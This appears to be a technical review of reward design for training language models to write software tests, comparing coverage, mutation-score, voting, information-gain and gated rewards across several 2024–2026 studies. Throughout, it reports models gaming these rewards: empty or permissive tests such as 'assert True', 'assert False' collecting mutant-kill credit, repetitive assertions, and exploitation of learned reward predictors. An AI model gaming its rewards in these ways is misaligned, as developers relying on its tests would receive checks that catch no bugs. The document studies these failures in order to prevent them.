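Compared with the ordinary prompt, the supervisor increased line coverage by 5.5 points and mutation score by 5.1, which is direct evidence that pursuing coverage can also improve fault finding. The improvement seems to come from reaching more code, since the ratio of mutation score to line coverage is between 0.77 and 0.78 in all three rows. Stricter checks on the code the tests reached should have raised that ratio.

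The supervisor had little opportunity to game its reward because it could choose among only three actions and its training didn't change how the agent wrote assertions. Training the test writer itself on the same reward could have a different result.

Gu and colleagues also keep a round's tests only if they all pass on the current code and coverage doesn't fall. This filters out broken tests, but also any test that exposes an existing bug, and the supervisor gets the 0.5 penalty for that round. The method is therefore better suited to catching faults that later changes introduce.

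Another option is to reward mutation score directly. *MIST-RL* (2026) warns that rewarding total coverage leads to redundant tests for easy targets, and it rewards a test only for killing mutants that no earlier test has killed. *Ockhamareto* (2026) records which test first kills each mutant, so that training can credit individual tests instead of the whole suite. These rewards make it harder for an agent to earn much without checking results, but it could still learn to collect accidental kills from crashes.

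### Rewarding rarely reached code in fuzzing

Coverage is a better proxy for fault finding when faults cause crashes, because a test then doesn't need an assertion to expose them. Masud and colleagues recommend execution results as the main reward for test generation, with coverage added to encourage exploration in fuzzing. *CovRL* (Eom, Jeong and Kwon, 2024) describes an earlier fuzzer that uses a language model to alter JavaScript programs and runs them on JavaScript engines, the software that executes JavaScript in web browsers. The researchers built the engines with a tool that detects memory errors.

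An altered program earns −1 if it has a syntax error, −0.5 if it has another error, such as a reference to an undefined variable, and between 0.5 and 1 if it is valid. Some earlier fuzzers rewarded valid inputs for covering more of the code reached so far, so an input could score highly without reaching anything new. Eom and colleagues give more weight to locations in the code that fewer earlier inputs reached. Giving every valid program at least 0.5 might encourage trivial ones, but the researchers limit this by training only on inputs that reached new code.

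The experiments compared several rewards on V8, Google's JavaScript engine, in five-hour runs repeated five times. Coverage here is the number of distinct jumps between blocks of code.

| How the fuzzer alters programs | Inputs with errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes, no language model | 88.8% | 53,936 |
| Language model with supervised training only | 74.9% | 61,947 |
| Reward of 1 for any new coverage | 71.8% | 57,735 |
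| Reward for the share of known code covered | 74.2% | 61,331 |
| Reward for rarely reached code | 61.5% | 74,574 |

Training with the two simpler coverage rewards produced no higher coverage than supervised training, so the choice of coverage reward mattered more than whether training used one.

When the researchers trained with the best reward for three passes over the data per cycle instead of one, the error rate fell from 61.5% to 56.9%, but coverage also fell, to 69,517. They attribute the drop in coverage to overfitting, which makes the inputs less varied. The result resembles the timid behaviour that heavy penalties for invalid tests can encourage, but the experiment doesn't show whether the penalties caused it.

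In 24-hour runs on four engines, the trained fuzzer found 13 distinct bugs, while five other fuzzers each found four or fewer. In week-long runs on eight engines, it found 48 bugs, 39 of them previously unknown. These counts are more convincing than a rise in coverage alone. Montage, another fuzzer based on a language model, reached more code than the standard fuzzer AFL in three of the four engines but found no bugs, while AFL found two. Eom and colleagues compared the rewards only on coverage and errors, so it isn't clear whether rewarding rare code helps the fuzzer find more bugs than the simpler rewards do.

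### Rewarding the form of a test

Steenhoek and colleagues used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to check each test for seven properties. A good test has correct syntax, contains an assertion, calls the method under test, includes a comment and has a descriptive name. It also avoids repeating an assertion immediately and contains no conditional statements or exception handling. They trained Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on C# methods, rewarding different combinations of these properties.

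The best version rewarded tests for calling the method under test and for containing no conditional statements or exception handling. The share of tests that called the method rose by 17.9 points to 90.8%, and 99.6% of the tests had correct syntax. The share with an assertion rose by 23.2 points to 96.5%, even though assertions weren't part of the reward. About a third of the calls in the data were inside assertions, so rewarding calls probably encouraged assertions too.

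The trained models got worse in other ways that the reward did not measure, writing fewer comments and descriptive names than the original Codex. The supervised training before reinforcement learning had already made both less common, and the researchers suspect it is the cause. They left the problem to future work.

They also observed shortcuts when they applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, which produced repetitive assertions or comments, or empty tests. An empty test has correct syntax and no repeated assertions, so it earns the full +1 if the reward is for avoiding repetition. In some cases, training also led the model to neglect every property except the one in the reward.

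Steenhoek and colleagues made three changes in response. They first trained the model on tests that already had good form. They also balanced the examples used to train the network that predicted the reward. They chose among saved versions of the model by a combined score for assertions, calls, repetition and conditional logic, rather than by the rewarded property alone. This score left out comments and names, so it couldn't prevent those from declining.

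Putting more properties in the reward didn't reliably help. A model rewarded for all four properties combined included assertions in 89.8% of its tests and called the right method in 84.7%, both lower than the best version's rates. The researchers suggest that the model settled on behaviour that earned a fairly high reward and stopped exploring.

They didn't measure mutation score or whether the tests compiled, passed or increased coverage. The tests had better form, but they may not have caught more faults.

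### Predicting results without running the test

Building projects and running tests on many mutants is slow. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, trained a model to predict from the text of the program and its tests whether each new test will run successfully, whether it will increase coverage and whether it will kill more mutants. The largest model they tried finished its predictions in under three hours, whereas the builds and test runs took several days.

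The best predictor had an average F1 score of 0.69 on validation data. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1. On separate tests written by six newer language models, the predictor had nine scores, one for each combination of prediction and programming language. Eight of them were between 0.54 and 0.60.

The predictor's errors also depended on which model had written the tests. Bruches and colleagues counted a test as useful if it ran correctly and increased either coverage or the number of mutants killed. The predictor rated 33% of GPT-5's tests as useful, close to the true figure of 36%. But this average combines large errors in opposite directions. The predictor estimated 41% for Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% for Java, where it was 7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it predicted 27% overall, but only 8% of the tests were useful. Rewarding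 every Gemini test that the predictor rated as useful would therefore give at least 70% of the rewards to tests that weren't.

A learned predictor therefore adds a risk that measured coverage doesn't have. Coverage can be the wrong thing to reward, but a coverage tool records which lines a test executed. A predictor can also be wrong about which lines those are, and training would favour the kinds of test it overrates. The errors could grow as the agent's tests become less like the predictor's training examples. Masud and colleagues likewise warn that learned evaluators may drift as models change.

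Steenhoek and colleagues also used a learned predictor, but theirs imitated a simple static analyser with almost no error on validation data, and they could check the final tests with the analyser itself. Bruches and colleagues haven't yet used their predictor in reinforcement learning, so no agent has had the chance to exploit its errors. If someone trains an agent with it, running a random sample of the highly rated tests would show whether the agent is exploiting them, and would take much less computation than running every test.

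## Experiments that reward tests for telling right code from wrong

A designer who has both correct and incorrect programs for a task can run each test on all of them and base the reward on the results, without needing a proxy such as coverage. The simplest version gives a test a reward of 1 if all the correct programs pass it and 0 otherwise, so a permissive test can earn the full reward even if the incorrect programs pass it too.

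Permissive tests are easy to write. Fan, Liu and colleagues point out in *ZeroCoder* (2026) that `assert True` is enough if a test can be any code. If a test must be an input with an expected output, an easy input makes it almost as permissive. In the sorting task, a function that returns its argument unchanged passes a test whose input is `[1]`.

### A reward derived from voting

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* derives a better reward from the way people use generated tests. Its method, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. To choose among several candidate programs, a user can run them all on m generated tests and pick the one that passes the most. The tests are useful if a correct program usually gets a higher count than a wrong one. The paper calls the probability of this the reward precision, and it depends on three quantities:

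- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct.
- p₀₁ is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p₀₀ is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

The model also assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, which is true if each input has only one right output.

Now compare a correct program with a wrong one on a single test. The correct program gains a point on its rival if the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p₀₁). It loses a point if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p₀₀. Otherwise the two programs tie. The correct program's expected lead per test is therefore

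$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00}$$

If the tests are independent, the average lead approaches μ as their number grows. The theorem states that the precision approaches 1 if and only if μ is positive, and that in this case

$$P(\text{correct program scores higher}) \ge 1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$$

A tester that writes only permissive tests has p_u = 1 and p₀₁ = 1, so μ is zero and every program passes the same number of tests. If a better tester writes correct tests 70% of the time, and wrong programs pass 36.5% of the correct tests and 9.1% of the wrong ones, μ is 0.42. With 16 tests, the bound guarantees a precision of only 29%, although the actual precision under the same assumptions is above 99%.

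The weak point is the assumption that p₀₁ is the same for all wrong programs. If a bug appears only after a sequence of operations that the tester never writes, p₀₁ is 1 for that program, and more tests of the same kind will not expose the bug.

### Scoring a single test

CURE estimates μ for each generated test from the programs the model has written for the task. A program counts as correct if it passes all the reference tests. If all correct programs pass the generated test, the estimate of p_u is 1, and μ is the share of wrong programs that fail the test. Otherwise the estimate of p_u is 0, and μ is minus the share of wrong programs that pass. Multiplying μ by the number of wrong programs turns these shares into counts, so a test that all correct programs pass earns one point for each wrong program that fails it, and any other test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

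The printed formula multiplies over all programs, which would make the product zero whenever a single program is wrong. The accompanying explanation makes clear that only the correct ones should count. With two correct and two wrong programs, the rule works like this:

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Naive reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
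| Perfect | 2 | 0 | 1 | +2 |
| Fails one correct program, passes one wrong one | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fails everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The naive reward gives the permissive test and the perfect one the same score. If these four tests form a group, normalisation gives both an advantage of +1. Under CURE's reward, the perfect test gets an advantage of +1.61 and the permissive one gets −0.23.

CURE can still reinforce permissive tests that get a reward of 0 while the model rarely writes better ones. Suppose six of eight tests have wrong expected outputs and score −1, while the other two are permissive and score 0. The permissive tests then get an advantage of +1.73. The rule also fails if none of the programs is correct, because a test that every program fails then gets the highest reward. A designer should skip such tasks.

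### What CURE's training achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 programming-contest problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests per problem. The programs earned one point for each reference test they passed. These are the averages over five benchmarks, where the last column is the accuracy when 16 generated tests choose among 16 programs:

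| Model | Tests that are correct | Programs correct on first attempt | Chosen program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 27.3% | 30.2% | 36.5% |
| 7B after training | 60.0% | 34.5% | 45.8% |
| 14B before training | 40.2% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| 14B after training | 82.9% | 42.1% | 53.8% |

The large rise in correct tests is little evidence of how permissive the tests are, because a permissive test also counts as correct. The last column is more informative. For the 7B model, using tests to choose among programs added 6 points to first-attempt accuracy before training and 11 points afterwards. Tests from a third CURE model, with 4 billion parameters, were also better than GPT-4o-mini's own tests at choosing among GPT-4o-mini's programs, by 5.5 points on average. However, fewer wrong tests would explain part of both gains even if the correct tests had become no stricter.

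### Rewarding information

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, argue that rewards based on pass rates cause "permissiveness collapse", in which the tester drifts towards trivial tests. Their method, CoVer, also trains one model in both roles. It scores a test by mutual information, which measures how much the test's results reveal about which programs are better. Each of 16 programs gets a correctness score, the share of reference tests it passes. The test's reward is

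$$\sum_{e,v} P(e,v)\,\log\frac{P(e,v)}{P(e)\,P(v)}$$

where e is pass or fail, v is a correctness score and P is a share of the 16 programs. If the results are unrelated to the scores, P(e,v) equals P(e)P(v), so every logarithm is zero. The same happens with a constant test. If every program passes, P(pass) is 1 and P(pass, v) is simply P(v), so the test earns nothing.

Mutual information doesn't show whether passing a test is a sign of correct or incorrect code. If all the good programs fail a test and all the bad ones pass it, the results still predict correctness perfectly. CoVer therefore sets the reward to zero unless the covariance between passing the test and the correctness score is positive, meaning that better programs tend to pass.

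In one training task, the programs had to count the sequences of N positive integers whose product is M. Half of the 16 programs were correct. One test used N = 3 and M = 12, for which the answer is 18. All eight correct programs and only one wrong program passed it, and the test received a reward of 0.685, close to the maximum of 0.693. Another test used N = 1 and M = 1, for which the answer is 1. All 16 programs passed it, and its reward was 0. Both tests are valid, so the naive reward would have been 1 for each.

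The graded score matters most early in training. Suppose a task has seven reference tests and a program passes each independently with a probability of 30%. Only about one program in 4,600 would pass all seven. With an all-or-nothing score, nearly every group of 16 programs would score all zeros, and no test can carry information about a score that never varies. A graded score would still separate a program that passes six reference tests from one that passes two. Assuming independence exaggerates the problem, though. The untrained 7B model already solved 21% of the contest problems in the evaluation.

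Graded scores also have a drawback, because 16 programs are a small sample for estimating mutual information. The test that earned 0.685 let one wrong program through but lost almost nothing for it. No test that nine of 16 programs pass can earn more than 0.685, so none of the programs that failed this test had the same score as the wrong program that passed. The scores therefore seemed to explain every result. With all-or-nothing scores, the same test would have earned 0.497.

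In the extreme case, where all 16 programs have different scores, any test that exactly half of them pass earns the maximum as long as the covariance is positive, however weakly its results relate to correctness. Discrete scores don't remove this bias, although Nunez and Najafirad say they make a correction for small samples unnecessary. By a standard approximation, if there were eight distinct scores, a test unrelated to correctness would have an estimated mutual information of 0.22 on average, nearly a third of the maximum.

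CoVer can also reward a wrong expected output. If no program is fully correct and the better ones share a bug, the better programs will pass a test that expects the buggy output, and the worse ones will fail it.

### Tests that repeat each other

A tester can earn reward many times for the same discovery. When *MIST-RL* had a specialised test-writing model write 20 tests per problem, the first five typically accounted for more than 85% of the mutation score. About 60% of the later assertions checked logic whose mutants had already been killed by earlier tests.

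Two tests can look different and still be redundant. In a CoVer task based on the Fibonacci sequence, one test checked the third term and another checked the fourth. Both rejected the same two programs, so the second test added no information about the 16 programs being tested.

Nunez and Najafirad describe the cost of such repetition with a formula for the effective number of tests,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

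where k is the number of tests and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their information estimates. With 16 tests and an average correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about two. The formula describes how noisy the average estimate is across all the tests. Removing a duplicate doesn't change the estimate for any remaining test, but it does change the update. If 12 of 16 tests repeat one fairly good idea, most of the update reinforces that idea, and the next group is likely to contain even more copies.

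CoVer therefore has the model write 32 tests and keeps 16. It drops invalid tests first, then tests that share an input with another test, and then tests that have the same pattern of passes and fails as another. Permissive tests all have the same pattern, so they tend to be dropped early. But dropped tests aren't used in the update, so the model isn't penalised for writing them. The filter can also discard a useful test, since two tests that give the same results on these 16 programs may give different results on the next one.

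Repetition is harder to discourage when a model writes a whole suite at once and every token gets the same advantage. In *Ockhamareto*, training a 4-billion-parameter model with a suite-level reward for validity and mutation score raised the share of mutants killed only from 14.5% to 18.9%, while the average number of tests, counting at most five per suite, grew from 2.5 to 3.4.

The full method gives a suite a bonus only if no other suite in the group beats it on quality or size without being worse on the other. It also adjusts the advantage of each test's tokens according to how many mutants that test was the first to kill. If three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, the adjustments are +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07.

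| Training | Mutants killed | Tests used, up to five | Tests that correct code passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite-level reward only | 18.9% | 3.4 | 42.0% |
| With the bonus for small suites | 41.2% | 3.1 | 77.1% |
| With credit for each test | 40.0% | 3.2 | 67.2% |
| With both | 49.9% | 2.6 | 68.8% |

Each change more than doubled the share of mutants killed. But adding credit for each test to the bonus for small suites reduced the share of valid tests from 77.1% to 68.8%. Such a suite may find more faults, but nearly a third of its tests reject correct code, so it would be a poor reward for a code-writing model.

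*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that less diverse tests caught fewer faulty programs, so more faulty programs earned the reward.

### Does the naive reward make tests collapse?

Nunez and Najafirad removed one part of CoVer at a time and measured how often the 7B model's first program was correct, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Average coding accuracy |
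|---|---|
| None | 30.18% |
| Programs only, no test-writing role | 33.51% |
| Naive reward for tests | 33.91% |
| CoVer without removing similar tests | 34.27% |
| CoVer with an all-or-nothing correctness score | 34.75% |
| Full CoVer | 35.94% |

More than half of the improvement came from training the model to write programs. The test-writing role added 2.4 points, but the full method took 72 GPU-hours compared with 46 for programs alone, so some of that gain might have come from training longer on programs. A second run of the full method reached 35.33%, which differed from the first by 0.61 points, so the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret with confidence.

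The table reports coding accuracy, so it can't show whether the tests became permissive. The naive reward did 0.40 points better than no tester, which is less than the difference between the two full runs. This is compatible with collapse, because CoVer rewards programs only on the reference tests, so a permissive tester can't change the coder's reward. If every test in a group were permissive, all would earn the same reward and drop out of the update, and training would be much the same as with no tester. A tester that was only slightly helpful could also produce the same gain.

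The paper also defines the naive reward in two ways. The main text gives a test a reward of 1 if all correct programs pass it, while an appendix uses the share of all programs that pass. The second version is worse because a good test loses reward for each wrong program it catches, and only a test that every program passes can earn the maximum. It is unclear which definition the result applies to.

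The experiments on CURE include a more direct measurement. After 100 training steps with the 14B model, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests under the naive reward and 36.5% under CURE's. They passed 14.7% and 9.1% of wrong tests, respectively. The naive reward therefore produced more permissive tests, but a complete collapse would have brought the 42.2% close to 100%. Without the same figures for the untrained model, we can't tell whether the naive reward made tests more permissive or just improved them less. Each run also trained its own coder, so the wrong programs may have differed between runs.

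In Fan and colleagues' system, ZeroCoder, the generated tests determine the coder's reward. ZeroCoder runs eight programs on eight tests and selects a set of programs whose results agree. Those programs earn a reward, and a test earns one if a program chosen at random from the set passes it. To discourage trivial tests, ZeroCoder also rewards a test for the share of that program's mutants it kills. The researchers then trained three models without this added reward. The test scores given below are averages of validity and mutation score over two benchmarks.

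| Model | Tests: untrained | Tests: no mutation reward | Tests: full method | Code: untrained | Code: no mutation reward | Code: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.6 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.8 | 45.8 | 51.3 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.6 | 51.9 | 54.1 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 42.2 |

Only Qwen3-4B wrote worse tests after training than before, and the combined score doesn't show whether its tests became more permissive or less often valid. The other two models wrote much better tests even without the mutation reward. Weak tests do more damage when they are used to decide which programs earn a reward. The mutation reward had a larger effect on code, at least for the 7B model, which gained 7.5 points with it and only 0.6 without it.

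Rewarding tests for rejecting wrong code can create the opposite shortcut, a test that fails every program. Under Fan and colleagues' formula, `assert False` earns nothing for agreement but gets the full reward for killing mutants, which reaches 1.5 late in training. A valid test that kills 20% of the mutants earns only 1.3. The trained models still wrote mostly valid tests, so the training code may count a kill only if the original program passes the test.

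In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured permissiveness on a fixed set of programs, which avoids comparing testers on different code. They trained an agent to repair bugs in software projects and to write a test for each repair. The reward for the test increased with each incorrect repair that one of its assertions caught. It fell by 0.5 if the test accepted the agent's own repair when that repair was wrong, and by 0.25 if the test rejected it when it was right.

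Reinforcement learning raised the share of incorrect repairs in the set that the agent's tests rejected from 73.0% to 87.4%. The tests also accepted more of the correct repairs, so the agent hadn't simply learned to reject everything. Training with a reward only for correct repairs achieved about a third of the improvement, which suggests that learning to fix code also makes tests less permissive. The experiment didn't include a naive reward for tests, so it doesn't show that such a reward makes them more permissive.

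Together, these measurements support the claim that tests trained only to agree with correct code reject less wrong code than they could, and that the harm is greatest when those tests also train the coder. This is a weaker claim than collapse. None of the experiments tracked permissiveness step by step under the naive reward, which would be the clearest way to see a drift towards trivial tests.

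### Dependence on reference tests

CURE needs no reference program, but Liang and colleagues emphasise that it still relies on reference supervision. It uses reference tests to decide which programs are correct, and CoVer uses them to calculate its graded scores.

Gaps in the reference tests can therefore limit what the tester learns. If the reference tests for the sorting task contain no duplicates, the program that drops duplicates counts as correct. This program fails a generated test that expects [1, 2, 2] from [2, 1, 2], so CURE treats the test as wrong and gives it a reward of at most 0. This discourages the tester from finding the bug that the reference tests missed. CoVer's graded score may reduce the effect, because the test can still earn a reward if better programs tend to pass it.

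The tests that CoVer's trained model wrote also missed some bugs. On new problems, 86.8% of the programs that passed all 16 generated tests were correct. In one training task, a program passed all 16 but failed four of the eight reference tests. It was supposed to copy one list into another but made both names refer to the same list. A test could expose the bug only by copying a list, changing one of the two and then reading the other, and no generated test did this. Some generated tests were also wrong, since 53.7% of the programs that failed between one and four of them were correct.

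Training without reference tests is possible but less stable. *EvolveCoder* (2026) requires at least one program to pass each new discriminating test and at least one to fail it. This excludes tests that every program passes, but a test with a wrong expected output still qualifies if a single buggy program produces that output. *EvolveCoder* also removes tests that fewer than 10% of programs pass because they are probably wrong, though some could be valid tests of hard cases.

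Fan and colleagues rely on agreement between programs and tests, but found that fixed rules for choosing the agreeing set can become less accurate as the model changes. With fixed rules, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average coding accuracy rose from 34.7% to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on the rule. Recalibrating the rule at every step with ten labelled problems raised it to 42.2%, close to the 43.2% achieved with reference solutions and tests for every problem. When they trained only the coder and took its rewards from a tester that they didn't train, accuracy fell below the original model's, to 31.1% with a fixed set of tests and 32.9% with new tests at each step.

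The 4-billion-parameter CURE model was a much better source of rewards. Over 150 steps, a 14B model trained on its tests improved about as much as one trained on reference tests. This result shows that a trained tester can reduce the need for reference tests on new problems. But the CURE model had itself learned from reference tests, so the result doesn't show that it could have learned without them.

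## Experiments with combined rewards and adversarial opponents

To catch a bug, a test needs both an input that the faulty program handles wrongly and the correct output for that input. CURE and CoVer score the two together. *ATGen* tried rewarding them separately, so that a test with only one of them still gets some reward. It also tried replacing the faulty programs with harder ones as the tester improves.

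### Separate rewards for outputs and inputs

Li and colleagues give their model a programming problem and a faulty program, and the model writes one test. GPT-4o-mini wrote the faulty programs, and the researchers kept 911 problem-program pairs for evaluation. They trained one model with three different rewards and measured how often it predicted the correct output, how often it chose a revealing input, and how often it did both. An input is revealing if the faulty program fails to produce the correct output for it.

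| What earns a reward | Correct outputs | Revealing inputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct output and, separately, a revealing input | 44.67% | 62.56% | 30.07% |
| Only a correct test that exposes the bug | 67.72% | 47.53% | 29.74% |
| All three parts combined | 65.64% | 47.09% | 30.29% |

With the separate reward for revealing inputs, the model produced many more of them but predicted the right output for only 48% of them, compared with 63% when only complete success earned a reward. As a result, the share of successful tests barely changed.

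It isn't clear what the three parts of the combined reward are. *ATGen*'s standard reward gives equal weight to a correct output, a successful test and the right format. If the third part were the reward for finding revealing inputs instead of the right format, the model should have found more of these inputs than it did.

The three rewards led to 274, 271 and 276 successful tests out of 911. They differ by at most five tests, which is less than the sampling error of about 14 tests, or 1.5 percentage points. Behaviour changed much more, with correct outputs varying by 23 points and revealing inputs by 15. Changing the batch and group sizes in other *ATGen* runs moved these measures by only about four and two points.

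One run per reward is therefore fairly good evidence that partial rewards changed the model's behaviour, but weak evidence for Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that changing the reward doesn't fundamentally improve the final result. A different model, a different weighting or longer training might have raised the success rate above 30%.

### The same question with repeated runs

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, made a similar comparison with three training runs per reward. Their model has 9 billion parameters and writes five tests from a problem description, without seeing any program. The full reward is

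$$R = 0.05F + 0.05Q + 0.15V + 0.25C + 0.25K + 0.25O - 0.10L$$

where F is 1 for the right format, Q scores the number of distinct tests, V is the share of valid inputs, C is the share of fully correct tests and L penalises excessive length. K is the share of a fixed set of wrong programs that the correct tests catch. O is the share that the inputs would catch if every expected output were correct. One version of the reward leaves out both K and O, and another leaves out only O. These are the averages on 142 problems after 50 updates:

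| Training | Correct tests | Wrong programs the inputs could catch | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59% | 24.06% | 12.23% |
| Without K or O | 47.04% | 21.60% | 14.36% |
| With K | 45.59% | 23.59% | 14.19% |
| With K and O | 40.66% | 24.43% | 13.67% |

Again, the rewards changed the inputs and the correctness of the outputs but had little effect on the number of bugs caught. The trained models' averages in the last column differ by 0.7 points, while individual runs with the full reward ranged from 11.92% to 14.77%. The model with no reward for catching bugs caught as many as the others, although its inputs became less revealing than the untrained model's in all three runs.

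Correctness could have fallen because training damaged the models' ability to predict outputs, or because the models chose harder inputs. To find out which, the researchers collected the inputs from each model on 64 training problems and had every model predict the outputs for all of them. On identical inputs, the model trained with K was 1.2 points more accurate than the one trained without K or O. But its own inputs were harder, and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average across the models. Both differences had the same direction in every run. Adding O as well may have slightly harmed prediction, since accuracy on identical inputs fell by 0.8 points.

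Rewarding a model for choosing the most revealing inputs doesn't teach it to predict their outputs, which is especially difficult. For inputs that could catch more than half of the wrong programs, the model trained with the full reward predicted only 3 of 27 outputs correctly.

### Adding rewards or gating them

The first reward in *ATGen*'s comparison adds its two parts, so an input that reveals a bug earns credit even if the expected output is wrong. *ATGen*'s standard reward is gated, meaning it gives credit for exposing a bug only if the expected output is correct.

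Suppose a model can choose among three kinds of input. It always predicts the output correctly for easy inputs, but these rarely reveal the bug. Extreme inputs always reveal the bug, but the model usually gets their output wrong. The last three columns give the average reward under three schemes. The added scheme gives 1 for a correct output and 1 for a revealing input. The two gated schemes give 1 for a revealing input only if the output is correct, plus either 1 or 0.2 for the correct output.

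| Input | Correct output | Revealing | Both | Added | Gated, 1 for output | Gated, 0.2 for output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 15% | 15% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| Moderate | 70% | 50% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Extreme | 25% | 100% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Moderate inputs catch the most bugs, but adding the rewards together favours extreme ones. Gating removes that incentive, but easy inputs become the best choice if a correct output alone earns a full point. Moderate inputs are the best choice only if a correct output earns less than 0.83, so the size of this reward matters, as does the penalty threshold for invalid tests.

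*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) compared gating and addition directly, using a second network to score the steps in a test generator's reasoning. The generator succeeded 27.7% of the time when these scores counted only for tests that were correct and exposed the bug, 24.0% when they counted for tests that met either condition, and 23.3% with no gate. Without a gate, the generator learned to exploit the scoring network, which can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar reasoning. The scores are still useful with a gate because some successful tests come from careful analysis of the bug and others from flawed reasoning.

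Other reward schemes use gates for the same reason. In *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026), a model plans tests for hardware designs and earns credit for detecting mutants only if the plan works on the original design. *MIST-RL* gives credit for the quality of a test's assertions only if the test kills a new mutant, and caps that credit so that the model can't keep raising it by adding assertions.

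Gating can also make rewards sparse again. When every expected output in a group is wrong, an added reward can still favour inputs that reveal faults. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, reports that an agent stopped gaming rewards for desired behaviours when they were made conditional on correct answers. But it warns that this worked because partly correct answers could also earn those rewards. If almost every attempt scores zero, it recommends starting with supervised training, giving partial credit or using a curriculum.

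### A reward in stages

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, used several gates in sequence to train an agent that writes tests for bugs in real software projects. The agent reads a bug report, explores the project and submits a test. A useful test fails on the original code and passes on the reference solution, which is the project's accepted fix. The researchers also run the test on up to eight other proposed fixes that they know to be right or wrong. The reward is

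$$r = \begin{cases} -0.2 & \text{if there is no valid submission} \\ 0 & \text{if the test doesn't separate the original code from the fix} \\ 0.2 & \text{if it does, but } BA < 0.8 \\ 0.5 & \text{if it does and } 0.8 \le BA < 1 \\ 1 & \text{if it does and } BA = 1 \end{cases}$$

BA stands for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct fixes that a test accepts and the share of wrong fixes that it rejects. A test that accepts every fix has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, as does one that rejects every fix. With four correct and four wrong fixes, a test that accepts all the correct ones and rejects three of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and earns a reward of 0.5. If it rejects only two of the wrong ones, its balanced accuracy is 0.75 and the reward is 0.2.

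A permissive test earns nothing because it passes on the original code. A valid submission with a wrong expectation also earns nothing, so the agent loses no reward by attempting a hard test instead of a permissive one. The training procedure subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the reward differences between stages keep their intended size.

Before training, 22.2% of the agent's tests failed on the original code and passed on the accepted fix. Supervised training on 5,000 examples from a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and 200 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. Without the supervised stage, the reward stayed low and fluctuated. The untrained agent often submitted nothing valid or earned zero on every attempt, which left it little to learn from.

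The supervised examples also mattered. In another run, they came from a different model and didn't include its reasoning. The agent reached a similar 35.4% after supervised training, but reinforcement learning raised it only to 36.2%. Both the source of the examples and the visible reasoning changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. All these runs used the same staged reward, so they don't show whether the stages work better than a simpler reward.

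The 62.2% measures only the condition that earns the first 0.2. A separate agent that used the tests to repair code provides indirect evidence that they also judge other fixes well. That agent solved 61.2% of tasks without generated tests. Tests from the untrained test writer lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from the trained one raised it to 64.1%.

A gate can also reject good work if its check is wrong. In one version of the repair agent's training, a correct fix earned a reward of only 0.1, instead of at least 1, if a generated test rejected it. That agent solved 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.6% for one trained with a reference test.

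### Choosing programs that pass the current test

Once a tester can catch most of the faulty programs in its training data, it has little left to learn from them. *ATGen* tries to prevent this with an adversarial curriculum, which replaces those programs as training goes on:

1. The tester writes a test for a faulty program.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes several new programs from the problem description alone, without seeing the test.
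3. A program qualifies if it passes the tester's test but fails at least one of the human-written reference tests.
4. A qualifying program replaces the old one in the training data, and the tester has to find its bug.

In the sorting task, the test that expects [1, 2, 2] from [2, 1, 2] catches a program that drops duplicates. Another program might sort numbers by their absolute value, which passes this test but fails on negative numbers, so that program becomes the next challenge. The difficulty rises because the researchers select programs that the current test misses. The code-writing model doesn't learn.

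The researchers tried replacing programs every time and replacing them only after the tester had caught the current one. A possible weakness of replacing them every time is that a program with an obvious bug can still qualify by matching a test's incorrect expected output.

| Training | 3B: correct outputs | 3B: successful tests | 7B: correct outputs | 7B: successful tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
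| None | 14.05% | 6.58% | 26.56% | 14.37% |
| Fixed faulty programs | 66.95% | 29.96% | 71.56% | 34.02% |
| New programs every time | 68.93% | 32.38% | 74.97% | 34.57% |
| New programs after a catch | 70.36% | 30.95% | 74.42% | 36.99% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on fixed programs. All four adversarial runs had a higher success rate than the matching run on fixed programs, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, which suggests a real but small benefit. Li and colleagues conclude that the smaller model benefits more from constant replacement and the larger one from targeted replacement. This conclusion rests on differences of only 1.4 and 2.4 points, and *ATGen* reports 36.99% in one place and 36.22% in another for what appears to be the same set-up.

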